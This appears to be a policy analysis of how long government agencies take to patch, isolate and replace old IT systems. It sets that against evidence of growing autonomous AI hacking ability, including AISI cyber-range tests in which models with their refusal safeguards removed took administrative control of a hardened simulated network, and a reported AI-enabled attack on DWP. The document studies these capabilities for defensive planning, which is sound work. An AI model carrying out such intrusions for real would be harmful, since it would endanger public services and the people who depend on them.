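Auditors studied many of the slow cases because they were late, and the emergency repairs are well known because they worked. The National Audit Office's list of ten British programmes is similarly skewed, because it includes only programmes that missed their dates. One was cancelled, and the other nine were late by a median of four years, including delays expected as of 2021. The auditors acknowledge that some programmes succeed, but suggest that these may not have had to deal with old systems.

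Results were better in a larger sample. *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that 1,870 of 4,677 projects (40 percent) went over budget and 495 (11 percent) cost more than twice the estimate. The median public project cost what the agency had estimated, although the mean was 2.1 times the estimate because of a few extreme cases. But half of the public projects had estimates of $1.7 million or less, so most were far smaller than a new tax or benefits system. The sample probably also makes technology projects look more successful than they are, because it leaves out cancelled projects and only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers contacted agreed to share data.

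For 962 projects, Flyvbjerg and colleagues also had planned and actual durations, and the delays were consistent with a power law too. Among projects that took at least 1.08 times as long as planned, their estimate implies:

share that took more than x times as long as planned = (x ÷ 1.08)^(−2.3)

Universal Credit took about 2.25 times as long as planned. The formula gives (2.25 ÷ 1.08)^(−2.3), so about 18 percent of late projects would overrun their schedules by at least that much. The slowest projects on GAO's list of urgent old systems may therefore take longer than the list's completion rate suggests.

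The table's 23 cases are too few to separate the seven explanations, even with more detail about each case. If each explanation either applies to a case or does not, there are 128 possible combinations. The explanations also tend to occur together. The three repairs all had outside deadlines, set by the calendar, a supplier and the start of insurance cover, while none of the replacements is known to have had one. Nobody can tell from these cases how much of the repairs' speed came from the kind of work and how much from the deadline.

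The reasons a project was fast or slow are also easier to see once it has ended. In 2018 the replacement for Interior's dam controls had few users, a complete plan and a two-year schedule, so it would have looked like one of the safest projects in the table.

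## What the record predicts about hardening against AI-equipped attackers

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete without human help. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Half the projects on GAO's 2019 list of old systems would take about seven years to finish, enough time for about 18 doublings at that rate. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but agencies cannot count on replacing their systems before attackers get much better tools.

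### How fast AI is getting better at attacks

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the measurement. The institute gives models self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a web application, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. If the horizon starts at H and doubles every d months, then after t months:

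horizon = H × 2^(t/d)

When d is 4.7 months, the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year. AISI's earlier estimate of eight months, from November 2025, gives less than threefold growth. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded both trends by a wide margin, though AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found that the horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used a 50 percent success rate, so its horizons are not comparable with AISI's, but the growth rates are similar.

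These figures are uncertain for long tasks. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure how much better the newest models are. AISI also limits how much text a model can process per task, which keeps the results comparable over time but understates what a well-funded attacker could do.

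AISI also tests models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges, because breaking into an organisation takes more than solving separate puzzles. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

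In the test described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to take administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. They designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the protected services, and built their own tools. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, perhaps for the first or fastest run. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network.

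Real attackers would face obstacles that Zero Energy lacked. The models ran without the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, and no security staff were watching for intruders. One Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let a model reach protected services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside. But the network had no old systems to exploit and no employees to deceive.

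Peter Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest AI models could break into some British company networks on their own. But he said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

### How soon attackers use a new flaw

Attackers were getting faster before these models existed. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* cites figures from Google's threat researchers showing that the mean time between the release of a fix and the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means that, on average, the first attack came before the fix.

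The mean is negative because attackers exploit some flaws before a fix exists. If they exploit one flaw 40 days before its fix and two others 5 and 14 days after theirs, the mean is −7 days, but an agency that patched within four days would have been safe from two of the three attacks. Patching quickly is therefore useful even when the mean is negative, but an agency also needs ways to limit the damage from attacks that come before a fix.

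*2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), from the security company Rapid7, instead measures the days from a flaw's publication until CISA adds it to the list of flaws that attackers are using. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in a year, though part of that fall could come from CISA updating its list faster. Rapid7 also found confirmed attacks on 146 newly published serious flaws in 2025, up from 71 a year earlier but still only 0.8 percent of the total. An agency that could predict which flaws attackers would use would have little urgent patching to do.

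AI does not explain most of this speed. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, says Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

That may have changed in late 2026. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers used familiar weaknesses, but AI let them search for them faster, more persistently and at low cost.

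### The case for expecting years of exposure

If past projects are the best guide, many public systems will stay exposed well into the 2030s. At the completion rate for GAO's list, about three-quarters of the projects unfinished today would still be unfinished in three years. Hamed Okhravi and his coauthors expect full adoption of memory-safe systems to take even longer, probably decades, according to MIT's *Memory safety is at a tipping point*. Such systems block a common way for attackers to take control of a computer, which is to make a program read or change parts of memory it should not touch. The researchers advise organisations to start with their most important systems.

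The usual reply is that this record covers replacing systems, while most hardening means repairing them. The NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy test supports this. It tells organisations to disconnect services that do not need the internet, keep track of the rest, watch for intruders, protect administrators' accounts and practise recovering from an attack. Only systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor have to be replaced or taken offline. Agencies told GAO that only about a quarter of the 69 old systems in its 2025 review had vulnerabilities that required modernization to fix.

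Even without a new core system, an agency can defend against most of the routes attackers commonly use. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* cites the NCSC's annual report, which found that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began when attackers exploited a public-facing application, sent a deceptive message, used a valid account or exploited a remote-access service.

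But governments have also been slow at small changes, as the missed British hardening target shows. Haigh admitted that none of his advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He presumably repeated it because British organisations had not followed it. He also asked them to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, while the median organisation in Verizon's figures took 43 days to fix a flaw that attackers were already using.

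The reply therefore shows that faster hardening is possible, but not that it will happen. It also means that a good forecast should be based on similar projects, because the time an agency needs for a new sign-in rule is a poor guide to the time it needs for a new pension system, and vice versa.

### AI on the defenders' side

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that AI can remove whole classes of software flaws instead of patching them one by one. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) proposes a non-profit that would use AI to rewrite 100 million lines of widely used open-source code before 2030 in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. IFP says these errors cause about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities in code written in the older languages C and C++. The project would cost $100 million over five years, and IFP estimates it would save about $2 billion.

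Coding speed is no longer a serious objection to this plan. At the pace of the Bun port to Rust described earlier, almost 49,000 lines a day, a single project would reach 100 million lines in about five and a half years. Several teams could get there much sooner.

IFP's budget, which comes to $1 a line, is more doubtful. Wallach (2026), in a keynote at a security conference, cited an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. That estimate may assume mostly human labour, but IFP still needs AI to remove almost all of that cost, including the cost of checking the results. Wallach added that Google had been rewriting sensitive parts of Android in Rust for several years and still had some memory errors, though far fewer.

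IFP says that code translation is now fast enough that human review is the main bottleneck. It also concedes that a safer library protects nobody until organisations install it, and that critical infrastructure often runs outdated software because its operators fear disrupting stable systems. If IFP's project finished a safer library in 2028, a benefits agency with an unsupported web server could still go years without its protection.

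The proposal also covers only part of the problem for core systems. COBOL programs rarely manage memory by hand, so rewriting them in Rust would remove few memory-safety flaws. An agency would benefit mainly from safer versions of the libraries around its core system, such as those that read files or handle network connections. IFP suggests that the government could spend some money translating its own old code, but the agency would have to recover the rules, as in any other rewrite.

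### What faster coding does to a ten-year project

Suppose that a project takes T years, that coding accounts for a share s of that time, and that AI makes coding k times faster. If nothing else changes, the new time is:

T × (1 − s + s/k)

The formula is a form of Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much a faster part speeds up a whole computer. If coding takes up 30 percent of a ten-year project and AI makes coding ten times faster, the project would take 10 × (0.7 + 0.03) = 7.3 years. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would take seven years.

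To finish much sooner, the agency has to speed up other steps too. The table shows an illustrative ten-year project in which testing becomes three times faster and procurement twice as fast. All the shares and speeds are assumptions.

| Step | Share of the time (percent) | Years before | Times faster | Years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 30 | 3.0 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Testing | 25 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.8 |
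| Procurement | 15 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Everything else, such as settling rules, correcting records and training staff | 30 | 3.0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Total | 100 | 10.0 | | 4.9 |

Faster testing saves 1.7 years here, more than half as much as a tenfold improvement in coding does. Faster procurement saves another nine months. Work that AI has not shortened then takes up more than 60 percent of the remaining time, so a further improvement in coding would save little.

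AI could also lengthen a step. If coding became ten times faster but the extra code doubled testing time, and nothing else changed, the project would take 9.8 years. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that coding activity has risen much more than releases, which suggests that checking limits the gain, although they did not study government projects.

Few measurements show how project time divides between stages, and the available ones do not separate out coding. The FAA took an average of four years and seven months to set project baselines, and its modernization projects took more than 12 years on average after planning. If the two averages describe similar projects, planning took at most about 28 percent of the total time.

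Universal Credit's dates give a rough limit on what faster coding could have saved. The programme took eight years to reach every Jobcentre and another seven and a half to move the remaining claimants over. Even if DWP had spent all of the first eight years coding, coding ten times faster would have cut that stage to about ten months, and the programme would still have taken more than eight years. DWP spent much of that stage on other work, so the saving would have been smaller.

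In the formula, the steps happen one after another. In practice they overlap, and some of the time is spent waiting for a budget or a commissioner's decision. Faster coding could shorten a project indirectly if it let the agency finish before its leaders or funding changed. A two-year project has fewer chances than a ten-year one to be interrupted, as the IRS's work on the master file was.

### Whether a crisis makes institutions move

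One reason to expect faster progress than the record suggests is that institutions often act only when they have to. Estonia took its weak identity cards offline within 65 days, and CMS repaired HealthCare.gov in two months. A serious AI-enabled attack on a public service may bring the money and authority needed to act.

Britain's DWP suffered such an attack on 26 November 2026. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that the department followed a rehearsed plan and took its online services for Universal Credit, the state pension and disability benefits offline as a precaution. It kept paying people and assigned 600 extra staff to its telephone lines. The services were still down on 1 December (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*).

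It is unclear how much AI contributed to the attack. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the government was "confirming" an AI-enabled attack, but his office said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI was involved. The government has not said whether AI helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. It has also not said which systems the attackers reached, so outsiders cannot judge whether old software was to blame. Universal Credit is one of the newest core systems in British government, but DWP still had to take the Universal Credit website offline.

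Burnham ordered a rapid assessment of cyber defences in every department and asked DWP to commission an expert review. These responses were quick, but they will not harden any systems until someone carries out their recommendations. The National Audit Office had given the government a detailed account of its weaknesses almost two years earlier.

Past emergencies mostly sped up repair and isolation. The best example of a crisis speeding up a replacement is the FAA's pilot-notice system, and the FAA still took more than three years after the outage to shut down the old one. A crisis also helps most when crises are rare. CMS could borrow engineers from technology companies because few other agencies were asking for them. The NCSC supported organisations in 337 incidents in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant. If AI makes serious attacks more common, victims will compete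 for the same specialists.

Waiting for a crisis before hardening systems also means accepting the damage from the first one. Ransomware groups now try to destroy a victim's ability to recover, and Mandiant saw them target backups in 2025. An agency that loses its only good copy of its records cannot get them back with a larger budget.

### Slow adoption and the time before a capability spreads

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a technology affects the world when people adopt it, which usually takes much longer than inventing it. Organisations are especially slow to adopt AI where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, society has more time to adjust than the pace of AI's improvement on tests suggests, and should use that time to become more resilient.

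The argument is persuasive for hospitals and tax agencies, which need approval before they can change how they work. Criminals don't need approval, and they can tolerate a tool that fails on nine targets out of ten, which a benefits agency could not. Slow adoption could therefore delay defenders more than attackers.

Still, attackers do not use every capability as soon as it is available. Models could already do useful hacking tasks in 2025, but Mandiant found that most intrusions that year still relied on older methods, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The NCSC has reported a marked rise since September 2026, which is evidence that this delay is ending, though it did not say how large the rise was.

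Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, and she has proposed using it deliberately. Each capability becomes cheaper to reproduce over time, so governments probably cannot stop it from spreading, but they can prepare while only a few companies have it.

AISI has measured this buffer for hacking. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, trail the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on AISI's separate hacking tasks. Haigh expects open models comparable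 to Astra during 2027.

Four to seven months is enough for some hardening. In the 2015 sprint, agencies raised the share of users with strong authentication by 30 percentage points in about three months, although most employees already had the cards needed for it. An agency could use the time to list its internet-facing systems, disconnect those that don't need to be online, and rehearse a shutdown, as DWP had done. It could not replace a core system in that time, and in most cases it could not even choose a supplier for one.

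A buffer also protects an agency only while the companies that have the capability keep attackers from using it. If leading models keep improving, a new capability will start spreading every few months, each with its own buffer, so an agency needs a permanent team for this work more than a single emergency programme.

### Estimates for patches, isolation and replacement

The table gives rough estimates for an agency that starts now. They are judgements based on the cases above, and each holds only under its stated condition.

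| Work | Condition | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patch | The supplier has released a fix, and the agency knows where the product runs | Three days to three weeks for most affected systems |
| New security setting or sign-in rule | The agency can make the change centrally and already has the tools | Three months to a year to cover about three-quarters of users or domains |
| Emergency isolation | The agency has rehearsed it and can serve people another way | Hours to days |
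| Lasting isolation of an old system | The public does not need to reach it directly | A few months to just over a year |
| Replacement, at the past pace | Money and staffing stay as they have been | 7 to 11 years for half of projects |
| Replacement, with faster coding only | The 30 percent share and tenfold speed assumed above | 5 to 8 years for half of projects |
| Replacement, with faster coding, testing and procurement | All the speeds in the ten-year example | 3.5 to 5.5 years for half of projects |

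The estimate for patches depends mostly on preparation. An agency that has to search for every copy of a product, as many did after the PHP flaws, could pass the three-day mark before it installs anything. AI tools could shorten the search and testing, and automatic updates could cut the time to hours, as the NCSC wants. The estimate does not apply to unsupported products or the agency's own code, which have no supplier's patch, or to the last systems in each group. The IRS, for example, still had not extended phishing-resistant sign-in to every system 18 months after the deadline.

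Isolation is the fastest option for a system that an agency cannot patch, but the harm to people who need the service grows each day. DWP could manage without its websites for several days because payments went out automatically and staff could answer the telephone, though first-time applicants had a harder time. Lasting isolation suits internal systems better, such as Interior's dam controls, which took 13 months to regain conditional security approval. An agency can also isolate only part of a system. Kutscher recommends keeping backups separate from the directory that holds employees' accounts, so that an intruder who takes over the directory cannot delete them.

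The replacement estimates start from GAO's two groups, all 65 systems and the ten most critical, and apply the savings from the ten-year example. They are probably optimistic for a complete replacement, because agencies counted some repairs as finished modernizations and do not always switch off the old system. They also assume that the shares in the example are right and that future projects will be similar to past ones. An agency that can adopt a standard product, as HHS says it did for payroll, might finish sooner than all three ranges, while one with decades of special rules, such as Social Security, might take longer.

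Even in the most favourable of these cases, half the replacement projects that start at the end of 2026 would still be unfinished in mid-2030, about three years after the NCSC expects anyone to be able to download a model as capable as Astra. Until its project finishes, each agency has to protect the old system by patching it, securing its settings and isolating it, and it needs many of the same people to build the new one.
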